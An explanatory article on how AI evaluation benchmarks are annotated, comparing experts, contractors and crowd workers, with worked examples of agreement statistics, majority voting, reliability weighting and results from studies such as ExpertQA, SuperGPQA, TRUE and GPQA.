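# Expert and Crowd-Sourced Annotators in AI Evaluation Datasets

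## Who makes an evaluation dataset, and what counts as an expert?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble a written exam. They have from a few hundred to tens of thousands of questions, called items, and an answer key containing a reference answer for each item. A model scores a point when it gives the reference answer, so if the key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong.

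In many datasets, people write, label or check the items, though software can also gather or generate them. These people are called annotators, whatever part of the work they do, and the group a project recruits them from is its annotator pool. A pool may consist of surgeons, doctoral students, freelancers or anonymous workers on a website. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. All ten described having to choose a pool, which was by far the biggest decision in managing annotators. Seven said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using human experts regularly.

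### One question, from source to score

Suppose a team wants to test whether a model can do a hospital pharmacist's arithmetic. The team first chooses a source, which could be textbook exercises, the web, or pharmacists who can describe what they had to work out last week. One pharmacist remembers a query about a child's dose of paracetamol and writes an item from it. The child weighs 18 kg, the doctor has prescribed 15 mg per kilogram, and the liquid contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. How many millilitres should the nurse give? The dose is 18 × 15 = 270 mg and the liquid contains 24 mg per millilitre, so the reference answer is 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25 ml.

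Next, someone labels the item by tagging it "pharmacy" and "calculation" and rating its difficulty. Then a second pharmacist reviews it by solving the problem without seeing the answer key. The reviewer also gets 11.25 ml, but points out that a child may have four doses in a day, so a careful reader could answer 45 ml. The writer adds "in a single dose" to the question. Some teams also apply a difficulty filter at this point, which keeps an item only if chosen AI models fail it and would remove this one.

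This item is simple to grade because a program can compare the model's number with 11.25. If the item had asked the model to explain the dose to a worried parent, there would be no single correct wording. The team would need a rubric, a written list of criteria, with perhaps one point for the right volume and another for the minimum gap between doses. A person or a second model would then use the rubric to grade the answer.

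Different people can do each of these jobs, and the jobs call for different checks. Harvey and colleagues distinguish producing new data, labelling existing data and evaluating it against a rubric or a preference. Writing the dose question is production. When two people tag the same question, their tags can be compared directly. But two pharmacists working independently will almost never write the same question, so comparing their questions shows little about quality, and somebody has to inspect each one.

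Real projects also return to earlier steps. Harvey and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team designs the task, recruits annotators, collects their work, and assesses its quality. If the quality is too low, the team changes the process or the annotations. Once it is high enough, the team settles on a final answer for each item, a step called adjudication.

### Experts, contractors, crowd workers and volunteers

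The most useful division of annotators comes from Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, who examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. They use four categories:

- **Experts** annotate because of their knowledge of the subject or their earlier experience with the task.
- **Contractors** are people whom the project hires individually, such as student helpers or freelancers. The managers usually know them by name and can talk to them directly.
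- **Crowd workers** take small tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They are relatively anonymous, and there are often tens or hundreds of them, each handling a small part of the data.
- **Volunteers** work for free and without obligation, which excludes students who annotate as part of their coursework.

In the publications that Klie and colleagues examined, crowd workers were the most common choice for making annotations and experts the most common choice for checking them.

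These categories mix what a person knows with how the project found them, so a cardiologist who signs up to a crowd platform fits two of the four. Papers also classify the platforms differently. Klie and colleagues list Prolific, a website through which researchers recruit paid participants, among the sources of contractors. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) call it "a crowdsourcing platform" in *EXPERTQA*, and they used it to recruit experts.

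Malaviya and colleagues recruited participants as a crowd-sourced dataset would but required expert qualifications, so either label alone would describe their dataset incompletely. They wanted questions that professionals would put to an AI system, together with judgements of the answers. They drew up a list of fields from the names of university departments, and later revised it to keep a varied set in which they had enough experts. Participants needed a formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it. Each wrote five questions, at least two of them about a hypothetical scenario, and then judged AI-generated answers to their own questions claim by claim, which took about 14 minutes per answer. Participants earned $15 an hour, with bonuses for those who needed longer than planned. The dataset contains 2,177 questions in 32 fields from 484 participants in 26 countries.

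The opposite case is *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of 26,529 multiple-choice questions that the research group M-A-P built with experts, students and language models. *SuperGPQA* defines an expert as someone who holds a PhD or is studying for one. It uses "crowd-sourcing annotators" in an unusual sense, to mean undergraduates and master's students, mainly from Tsinghua, Peking and a few other leading Chinese universities.

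Each threshold admits people whom the other excludes. A first-year doctoral student straight from a master's course qualifies as an expert under SuperGPQA but lacks the three years of work that ExpertQA requires. An engineer with a bachelor's degree and ten years in practice meets ExpertQA's requirement but not SuperGPQA's doctoral standard.

Other projects use different criteria for expertise. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), a study of low-quality machine writing, used professional copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience as its experts. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), a benchmark of database queries, relied on three "industry experts" from Alibaba's internal crowdsourcing platform. They needed substantial experience with complex queries and first had to pass a test of ten realistic tasks. That test is arguably better evidence of competence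 than a degree, because it consists of the same kind of work. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of labels for opinions in text, treats students as a separate group from experts and crowd workers.

Even trained readers struggle to tell from a paper how expert its annotators were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had academics read 41 papers, mostly on language processing, and code how each described its annotators. Two readers working independently chose the same level of expertise only 52.1% of the time. The team then used a language model to extract the same details from 1,603 more papers, which contained 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers described annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%. Papers therefore often label annotators "expert", or something similar, without the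 details a reader needs to judge that label.

Any claim that experts beat crowds, or that crowds match experts, therefore depends on whom the study put in each group. M-A-P's "crowd" was made up of students at selective universities, so any weakness it found in them is poor evidence about anonymous workers, who may do worse, or experienced freelancers, who may do better.

### Authenticity, diversity, professionalism and leakage

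The choice of annotator pool affects several properties of a dataset, and a pool that does well on one may do poorly on another. Authenticity is how closely an item matches work or questions that arise outside the test, including whether a person wrote it. For example, one participant in ExpertQA asked what an architect should consider when reusing the foundation of a demolished building, which is a practical problem and not one invented to fill a quota of architecture questions.

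Professionalism means the subject knowledge and care that annotators bring to an item. For example, liquid paracetamol for children comes in more than one strength in Britain, so a question about the dose cannot be answered unless it states the strength. A pharmacist knows to include this detail, but a writer without that knowledge may leave it out.

Researchers use "diversity" to mean the spread of subjects, styles, backgrounds and viewpoints, both in the items and among the annotators. If British pharmacists wrote the whole test, they would probably use "paracetamol" throughout, not "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug.

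Leakage is the exposure of items or answers to a model or its developer before the test. Researchers also call it contamination when the items enter the training data. While working on *SuperGPQA*, M-A-P noticed that several leading models often repeated the mistaken answers and reasoning found on certain exercise websites. It concluded that questions from such sites carried a significant risk of leakage.

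A pool that is strong on one of these can be weak on another. Ten pharmacists from a single hospital could write accurate items based on real cases, but the same local guidelines would shape all of them. If the pharmacists borrowed from an exam-preparation website, their items might also leak. A crowd from thirty countries might write far more varied items but get more of the doses wrong. ExpertQA's pool covered many subjects, but Malaviya and colleagues note that it reflects English speakers based mainly in Europe, the Americas and Africa.

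### What agreement between annotators can show

Teams rarely have an independent way to check whether their labels are correct, so they usually rely on inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often annotators give the same label.

Take two reviewers who each mark 100 items as sound or flawed, and who give the same mark to 90 of them. Whether 90% is good depends on how often they would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

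κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement. The term p_e is the share to expect if each reviewer kept the same overall proportion of "sound" and "flawed" marks but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and it falls below 0 when people agree less than chance predicts.

If each reviewer calls half the items flawed, both would say "sound" by chance 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and "flawed" another 25%, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

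Now suppose each reviewer calls only five items flawed, with no overlap between their choices. They still agree on 90 items, but p_e is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The team wanted to know which items are flawed, and the reviewers don't agree on any of them.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' readers also recorded whether each paper mentioned the annotators' nation of origin. They agreed in 88.7% of 71 tasks, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.052. Alpha is related to kappa, but it compares observed with expected disagreement and can handle missing labels and more than two annotators. Both figures would result if both readers answered "no" for 63 tasks and disagreed on the other eight. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that alpha is unstable with so few positive cases, and they do not interpret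 the low value as a sign of real disagreement.

Raw agreement percentages are still common. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, gives several examples, including 95.9% agreement on whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. It argues that no one can interpret such a number without a chance baseline. The same caution applies to ExpertQA, which checked a sample of labels in engineering and medicine and reports agreement above 85% for most properties, uncorrected for chance.

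There is also no firm line between good and bad values. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, considered values of 0.8 and above reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 good enough only for tentative conclusions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call their average of 0.585 decent. Klie and colleagues consider all such cut-offs arbitrary and found that published alphas rarely exceed 0.8.

Even a perfect kappa would not prove that any label is correct. In the example of the child's dose, two annotators might both overlook the words "in every 5 ml" and read the strength as 120 mg per millilitre. Both would then answer 2.25 ml, a fifth of the correct dose. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the process gives consistent results. It does not establish validity, meaning that the label captures what it is supposed to capture. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education,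 where annotators can agree closely about which pupils are engaged and an AI system can still consistently miss the pupils who engage quietly.

This can happen with experts too, and may be more likely when they have the same training. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that a uniform group of experts may agree highly while amplifying a shared bias. A team can also raise agreement in ways that reduce validity. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team switched to longer units of text to improve agreement. A sexual remark repeated within one exchange then counted only once, although she believed that repetition adds to its effect on listeners.

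Low agreement is just as hard to read. Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of trouble, which the dose question can illustrate:

- **Error:** an annotator slips in the multiplication.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions do not say whether a missing unit makes an item "flawed".
- **Impossibility:** the question omits the child's weight.
- **Subjectivity:** annotators differ over whether the item is "hard".
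- **Identity:** a language model supplied the label when the team wanted a pharmacist's judgement.

Retraining or replacing annotators can help with the first. It does nothing for a question that lacks the child's weight.

Sometimes only one person labels the data, so there is no agreement to measure. This is most likely with the scarcest kinds of annotators. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* rates its expert labels as the best, but they came from one person. In Klie and colleagues' own survey, the first author also did the coding alone and rechecked it in further rounds.

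Klie and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting part of the finished dataset, with a suggested minimum of 500 items, and reporting the share of errors. A smaller sample can give a badly wrong estimate. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations in news text, inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later went through the whole dataset and put the error rate at 23.9%.

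## Are several cheap labels as good as one expert label?

Expert labels are scarce and expensive, so dataset builders often collect several labels for each item from crowd workers and combine them. This removes most errors when the workers' mistakes are unrelated, but adding more labels does not correct a mistake that many workers make.

### The early case for crowd labels

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, chose five labelling tasks that already had expert labels. They collected ten labels for every item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at a total cost of $25.82 for 21,690 labels. For the two tasks that asked for ratings, they compared the workers' ratings with the experts' by correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship).

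| Task | Items | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 headlines | Correlation of 0.694 with experts | One expert: 0.603 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 pairs | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | An earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
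| Decide which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 passages | 99.4% correct | Best software: 98% |

On the headlines, a single worker agreed with the experts less than another expert did, but the average of four workers' labels agreed with them as well as one expert did. The number of workers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten fell slightly short for fear.

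In the "president" task, the workers' vote differed from the experts' answer only once, on a passage about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert label described him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed.

Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts could learn easily, and simplified one by cutting the possible relations between two events from fourteen to two. Their results are good evidence about judgements that most fluent readers can make, but not about those that need specialist knowledge, such as checking a drug dose.

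### How a majority vote removes mistakes

Suppose five annotators each mark a question as sound or flawed. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on an item makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

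The 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five annotators are right. A majority vote of five mediocre labels is correct about 84% of the time, and a vote of eleven would be correct about 92%.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when annotators are usually wrong. If each annotator is right 40% of the time on a two-way choice, the majority of five is right only about 32% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 25%. Individual accuracy can easily fall below 50% on items with a misleading wrong answer.

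For example, the first draft of the paracetamol question lacked the words "in a single dose". Five people who did not know that a child may have several doses a day would probably all mark it as sound. Their mistakes would not be independent, because they would all come from the same gap in knowledge.

Shared mistakes can make majority votes much less accurate, even when annotators' average accuracy looks fine. If annotators are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items but only 40% of the time on the rest, which are tricky, their average accuracy is 70%. A majority of five would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 84% if annotators were 70% accurate on every item. Eleven annotators would reach about 80%, but an unlimited crowd would fall to 75%, because it would get every ordinary item right and every tricky item wrong.

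### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority gives a careless worker the same vote as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, even when nobody knows the correct labels. It usually runs as follows:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses, to estimate how often the annotator says "flawed" when an item is flawed and when it is sound.
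3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each label is for each item, so that more reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version, the vote of an annotator with accuracy *a* has the weight log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). The weight is about 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and about 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so if the prior odds are even, it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a "sound" label from that person counts as evidence for "flawed".

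The full method keeps separate error rates for each true label. This helps when annotators favor one label, for example by marking almost every item "sound".

Snow and colleagues used the same kind of weighting but estimated reliability from a small set of expert-labeled items. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task.

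Both versions assume that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If most of the crowd shares a misconception, the original method will treat the crowd's wrong answer as the true label and give a low weight to the one specialist who disagrees. Expert-labelled items can expose the problem, but the project still needs experts to label them.

### When voting helps and when it fails

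Voting worked well in a recent study of abusive language. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) examined whether Reddit comments targeted a person or group. Five screened crowd workers labelled 498 conversations, and three experts, who were the paper's authors, labelled 39 of them.

Individual crowd workers agreed with each other much less than the experts did (kappa of 0.36 versus 0.58). But the crowd's majority label agreed with the experts' final label at a kappa of 0.58, about the same as the agreement among experts. The sample is small, and some of the remaining disagreement may reflect different views of what is offensive rather than mistakes.

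Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found the opposite on a task that requires close reading. They took 640 items from TRUE, a benchmark for deciding whether a text is factually consistent with its source, with 160 from each of four datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. One item was originally mislabelled "inconsistent", although the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016."

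The team collected new labels from three sources:

- Mechanical Turk workers labelled 400 of the items, with three workers per item. They needed at least 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate but received no special training. Each had to write a short explanation, and the team rejected 1,163 submissions while accepting 1,200.
- Two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, labelled all 640 items using four differently worded prompts.
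- Two experts, both authors of the study, labelled the items on which the models disagreed with the original label. They worked separately without seeing either label, and then discussed their differences.

The crowd workers' kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. The experts reached 0.49 before their discussion and 0.85 afterwards, although their items were harder. On the disputed items, the crowd's kappa was −0.004.

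Crowd labels were still less accurate than the models' labels after voting. Nahum and colleagues compared each source with their final labels using an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The models scored 0.83 and the crowd's majority vote scored 0.53. The crowd's score rose to 0.64 under a stricter rule that marked an item inconsistent if even one worker said it was.

The stricter rule probably did better because the workers tended to miss inconsistencies. Their majority vote labeled 75.8% of the items "consistent". Even among the items that all three workers labeled "consistent", 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the final labels. The experts also missed inconsistencies, though to a lesser extent. Of the labels they changed after discussion, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had seen a contradiction that the other had overlooked.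 On a task like this, a majority vote may discard the label of the only person who read closely enough.

The comparison favours the models because the experts rechecked only disputed items. When the models agreed with an incorrect original label, the error stayed in the final labels and the models' answer counted as correct. The crowd was also one of the cheaper options, as Nahum and colleagues acknowledge, and workers who labelled more items tended to do better.

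Training seems to help, but it doesn't eliminate labeling errors. Annotators for two of the original datasets went through two pilot rounds of training and reached agreement of about 0.7. Nahum and colleagues still judged 16.9% of the sampled labels wrong in one dataset and 21.2% in the other.

When the labels were corrected, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from second to eighth of nine. DeBERTa-v3 had been trained on the original labels, so it may have been reproducing some of their mistakes.

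### Harder labels and bigger gaps

The difference between annotator pools also depends on how much detail the label requires. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* compared two versions of a task on German restaurant reviews. In the simpler version, annotators chose what a sentence was about, such as food or price, and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the subject.

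Four sources labelled the same 1,000 sentences. The study recruited 30 crowd workers through Prolific, and each labelled 200 sentences for one version of the task. Each sentence got labels from three workers, at a cost of about £0.41 per sentence. Each sentence also got labels from three students on computing-related courses, who received course credit. The language model Gemma 3, with 30 examples in its prompt, labelled each sentence five times. A majority vote decided the final label for the crowd workers, the students and the model. The fourth source was a single expert, a doctoral student with experience of the task.

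The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences, which two experts had labelled. The table gives results for LLaMA 3.1 8B, the strongest model in most comparisons. Agreement and test results are both F1 scores out of 100, not corrected for chance.

| Source of labels | Agreement, simpler task | Agreement, harder task | Test score, simpler task | Test score, harder task |
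|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the simpler task, the source of the labels made almost no difference to the trained model, even though two students had misread the instructions and marked every unmentioned subject as "neutral". Their mistake is why the students' agreement was so low. The other students may have outvoted them.

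On the harder task, the model trained on the expert's labels scored six points higher than the one trained on the crowd's. Crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long, or split one phrase into several. Gemma's high agreement didn't guarantee quality, because it measured only how consistent the model was with itself. Gemma's labels produced a lower score than the students' did.

The expert result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because it comes from one person who reviewed existing labels rather than labelling the sentences from scratch. Those labels had already been checked by people and came from an earlier dataset that the same expert had helped to curate. The expert kept 1,333 labels, changed 92 and removed 10. Without a second reviewer for comparison, readers cannot tell the expert's skill from personal habit. Another expert might have marked many phrases differently,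 since even the two who labelled the test sentences reached an agreement of only 72.2 on the harder task.

The statistical tests also support the expert less than the raw scores do. When the researchers pooled all the models on the harder task, they reported only one significant overall difference, which was between the crowd's labels and the students'.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to benchmarks is that each wrong label in an answer key can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. In training, a model can often learn the right pattern despite scattered mistakes in the labels.

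### Rating the answers of AI models

Crowds may have more trouble judging the quality of an AI model's answer. Nahum and colleagues also analysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries with ratings from 2021. Five crowd workers and three experts had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on relevance, fluency, coherence and factual consistency. The crowd workers agreed with each other almost as well as the experts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 against 0.58. But the two groups' median scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.04.

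One possible reason is that crowd workers respond to features that are easy to see, such as length. Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* by having GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, while others contained planted factual errors or bad English, and each type came in long and short forms of about 100 and 50 words. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

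On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the answers. Twenty experts made 200 of the same comparisons. To count as an expert, a person needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so the experts were well-educated readers rather than specialists in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two answers have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a tie counting as half a win, is

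E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd rated a long answer with major errors above a short, correct one. The rating formula gives the long answer an expected score of about 58% against the short one among crowd workers, but about 31% among experts. Random clicking would pull all the ratings towards 1000 without favouring long answers, so carelessness alone can't explain why the crowd rated the long answer higher.

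Asking about accuracy separately did not fix this. The crowd's accuracy ratings for short answers were 963 when the answer was correct and 955 when it contained several major errors.

The experts were better at spotting serious errors but often let small ones pass. They rated a long answer with one minor factual error at 1137, only 25 points below the fully correct version. Agreement between individual crowd workers and experts was very low, with a kappa of 0.08. However, the expert sample was small, and the study dates from 2023, when the answers judged were simpler than many that models write now.

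### Experts disagree too

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how AI systems that control robots recognise and respond to risks, two experts independently graded 400 model responses. They marked each response pass or fail on specific points, such as whether it had identified the source of the danger. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

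Agreement was far lower in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in groups of three, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. They matched 53% of the time before the discussions, little better than chance, and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better only when researchers reported strong confidence in their revised judgements, reaching 68%.

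For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54.

The 77% is an estimate because often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other pair and checked which was higher. When they used only cases in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, they got 83%, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals. Both figures describe the clearest cases, so agreement on a typical pair of proposals would be lower.

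Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or a second expert could correct many of these mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. In those cases a single expert label records one informed opinion, and another competent researcher might reasonably give the opposite one.

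The best model in the original test, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. That score is best compared with the researchers' estimated 77% rather than with a perfect score, which the experts themselves would not reach.

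## Do experts produce harder questions?

The crowd workers in the previous section labelled existing text, which is a different task from writing new questions that a strong model gets wrong. In the best experiment on this task, experts trained and selected crowd workers, who then wrote harder questions, but the experts wrote none themselves. In benchmarks that experts do write, a difficulty filter often makes it hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the writers.

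### A randomised trial of expert feedback

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, recruited workers on Mechanical Turk who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate. The workers read short passages of American English, such as letters, travel writing and phone calls. For each passage they wrote two multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers assigned workers at random to one of four protocols:

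- **Baseline:** workers only wrote questions.
- **Justification:** workers also explained, in one to three sentences, how to reach the answer and what made the question challenging.
- **Expert feedback:** workers took a tutorial and then completed three practice rounds. After each round, experts graded their questions, sent them advice and dropped the weakest writers.
- **Crowd feedback:** workers took the same tutorial and practice rounds, but other crowd workers did the grading after the second and third rounds.

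The experts were the paper's authors and a colleague, all with research experience in language understanding. They knew how to test a language model, and the passages required no other specialist knowledge.

In the tutorial, workers judged which question in a pair was less ambiguous, harder or more creative, or had more tempting wrong options. They then wrote four questions, which three experts graded, and the top 60% of workers continued. Each practice round produced 400 to 500 questions, and the top 80% of workers went on to the next. Workers learned from the feedback how their difficulty and creativity scores compared with the average, which of their questions were ambiguous, and which had scored best and worst. Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, only 20% reached the final round, which supplied all the questions for the dataset.

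Crowd workers wrote every question in the trial, while experts graded, advised and decided who could continue. The baseline group was not screened this way, which makes the result hard to interpret. The experts may have taught people to write harder questions, or they may have selected people who already could.

A baseline question cost $1.75 and a question with a justification cost $2. Including the practice rounds, a question cost $3.76 with expert feedback and $5 with crowd feedback, which needed five paid graders per question in the later rounds. The $3.76 excludes the experts' time, about 30 minutes per worker, which would raise it to $4.23. After training, each new question cost $1.75 under either protocol, so a larger dataset would have a lower training cost per question.

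### How much harder were the questions?

Crowd workers checked the questions by answering them, and could mark any as invalid. Nangia and colleagues collected ten answers for each of 500 questions per protocol. They used a majority vote among four of the answers and the writer's own to set the answer key, and used the other six to measure human accuracy separately. The researchers then subtracted each model's accuracy, for RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, from human accuracy. A large gap means people can answer the questions but the model often can't.

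On questions with unanimous agreement about the answer, RoBERTa's gap was 13.9 points with expert feedback and 7.0 at baseline. The full results are less clear:

| Measure | Baseline | Justification | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa accuracy, all questions | 88.8% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| UnifiedQA accuracy, all questions | 93.6% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa gap, ten-answer sample | 8.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
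| UnifiedQA gap, ten-answer sample | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa gap, unanimous questions | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| UnifiedQA gap, unanimous questions | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Across all questions, each model's accuracy differed by half a point or less between expert and crowd feedback. On the ten-answer sample, the gap between human and UnifiedQA accuracy was slightly smaller with expert feedback than at baseline, because people also did worse on the expert-feedback questions (92.8% against 95.9%).

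The advantage of expert over crowd feedback becomes clear only after removing the questions that people disagreed about. Removing them is reasonable because an ambiguous question is not a fair test, but it leaves small samples. UnifiedQA missed about 20 of the 271 unanimous questions from the expert-feedback group and 13 of the 340 from the baseline. RoBERTa missed about 40 of the same 271 and 31 of the 277 from the crowd-feedback group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

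Experts also graded the tutorial and first practice round in the crowd-feedback protocol. Nangia and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 90 models' answers. In the crowd-feedback group, difficulty rose most between the first and second practice rounds, just after the experts' grading. Experts graded more consistently than crowd workers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 against 0.33. The trial is therefore better evidence that some expert feedback helps than that experts must grade every round.

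The extra difficulty seems to have come from subtler answer options. These averaged 9.1 words with expert feedback and 3.7 at baseline, where many were short phrases taken straight from the passage. When RoBERTa was shown the passage and options without the question, it still picked the right answer 69.9% of the time at baseline, but 52.0% with expert feedback. The questions themselves were more often generic with expert feedback, such as asking for the main point of the passage (about 15%, compared with 3% at baseline).

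Asking workers to justify their answers did little to make the questions harder, perhaps because many put no effort into the justifications. In a sample of 100 justifications, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others.

Models scored higher on all four datasets than on CosmosQA and QuAIL, two earlier crowd-written tests whose writers were told to write questions requiring particular kinds of reasoning, such as working out causes or the order of events. Such instructions may therefore add more difficulty than expert feedback does, although the two earlier tests also used different kinds of passages.

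RoBERTa (2019) and UnifiedQA (2020) are far weaker than current models. UnifiedQA answered 92.5% of the unanimous expert-feedback questions correctly, so a current model might miss almost none. There appears to be no replication with stronger models.

### Four reasons a question can be hard

A model can score badly on a question for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The question about a child's dose of paracetamol can illustrate four sources of difficulty, along with the results to expect when specialists and other educated people try to answer it:

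| Source of difficulty | Example | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The question leaves out the dose per kilogram | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
| Careful reading | A long note gives the child's weight at two different visits | Right if careful | Right if careful |
| Trick wording | The sentence leads readers towards the wrong number | Often wrong at first | Often wrong at first |
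| Wrong answer key | The key says 2.25 ml, not 11.25 ml | Score no point for the right answer | Score no point for the right answer |

Only specialist knowledge should produce a large gap between expert and non-expert scores. The best-known use of this idea is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Rein and colleagues (2024) reported that experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes, while non-experts with access to the web scored 34%.

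Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the non-experts scored only nine points above chance, even with web access and careful reading. Most of the questions must therefore have required knowledge that the non-experts could not easily pick up. The scores explain less about why the experts got 35% of the answers wrong. Some of those questions may have had incorrect answer keys or confusing wording, and others may have fallen outside an expert's branch of the subject.

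GPQA also applies the idea to individual questions. Its "Diamond" subset contains questions that experts answered correctly and non-experts got wrong. This removes many questions that need only careful reading, but the answer key can still be wrong. If the writer and the checking experts share a mistaken belief, a non-expert who finds the right answer online will be marked wrong, and the question will seem to require expertise.

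A large gap also shows only that answering a question takes expertise. A non-expert might have copied the question from an advanced textbook, although SuperGPQA had little success asking students to collect source material.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compares people with models to measure how well questions expose weaknesses in models. It estimates how likely each group is to answer each item correctly, and scores a dataset partly by the difference. When people answer an item correctly and models miss it, the answer key is unlikely to be wrong. Models did better than people on Bamboogle, an existing set of questions, so those questions were a poor way to expose weaknesses in models, however hard people found them.

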